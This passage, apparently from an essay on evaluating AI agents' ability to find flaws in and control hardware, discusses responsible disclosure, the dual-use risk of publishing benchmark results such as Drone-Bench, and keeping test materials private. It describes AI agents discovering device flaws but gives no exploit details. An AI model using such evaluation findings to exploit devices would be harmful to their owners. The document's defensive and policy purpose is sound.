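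Evaluators who find a flaw in a real product should report it to the maker first. Humphries adds that people who recover a protocol should work on devices whose owners have agreed, write new software instead of distributing extracted code, and leave authentication in place. Discontinued products are harder to handle because their makers may never fix the flaw. In that case, evaluators could warn owners that the device is unsafe and explain how to isolate it, without describing how to exploit the flaw.

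Withholding a method keeps it from others for less time than it used to. If one agent found a flaw for $20, another will probably find it soon. Evaluators should therefore use that time to get devices repaired or disconnected.

The tests can also do harm. In an online discussion that Andon Labs started about Drone-Bench, one participant worried that publishing results could prompt a lagging side to catch up, "turning something that was on nobody's mind into a race". Another comment said such evaluations are "for sure dual use" but that it is better to know. The second view is more persuasive for hardware control because companies are already connecting models to machines, and defenders can't prepare for an ability that nobody has measured.

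Keeping the test materials private reduces the danger, and the public still gets the scores. Andon Labs, for example, kept Drone-Bench private even from Anthropic.
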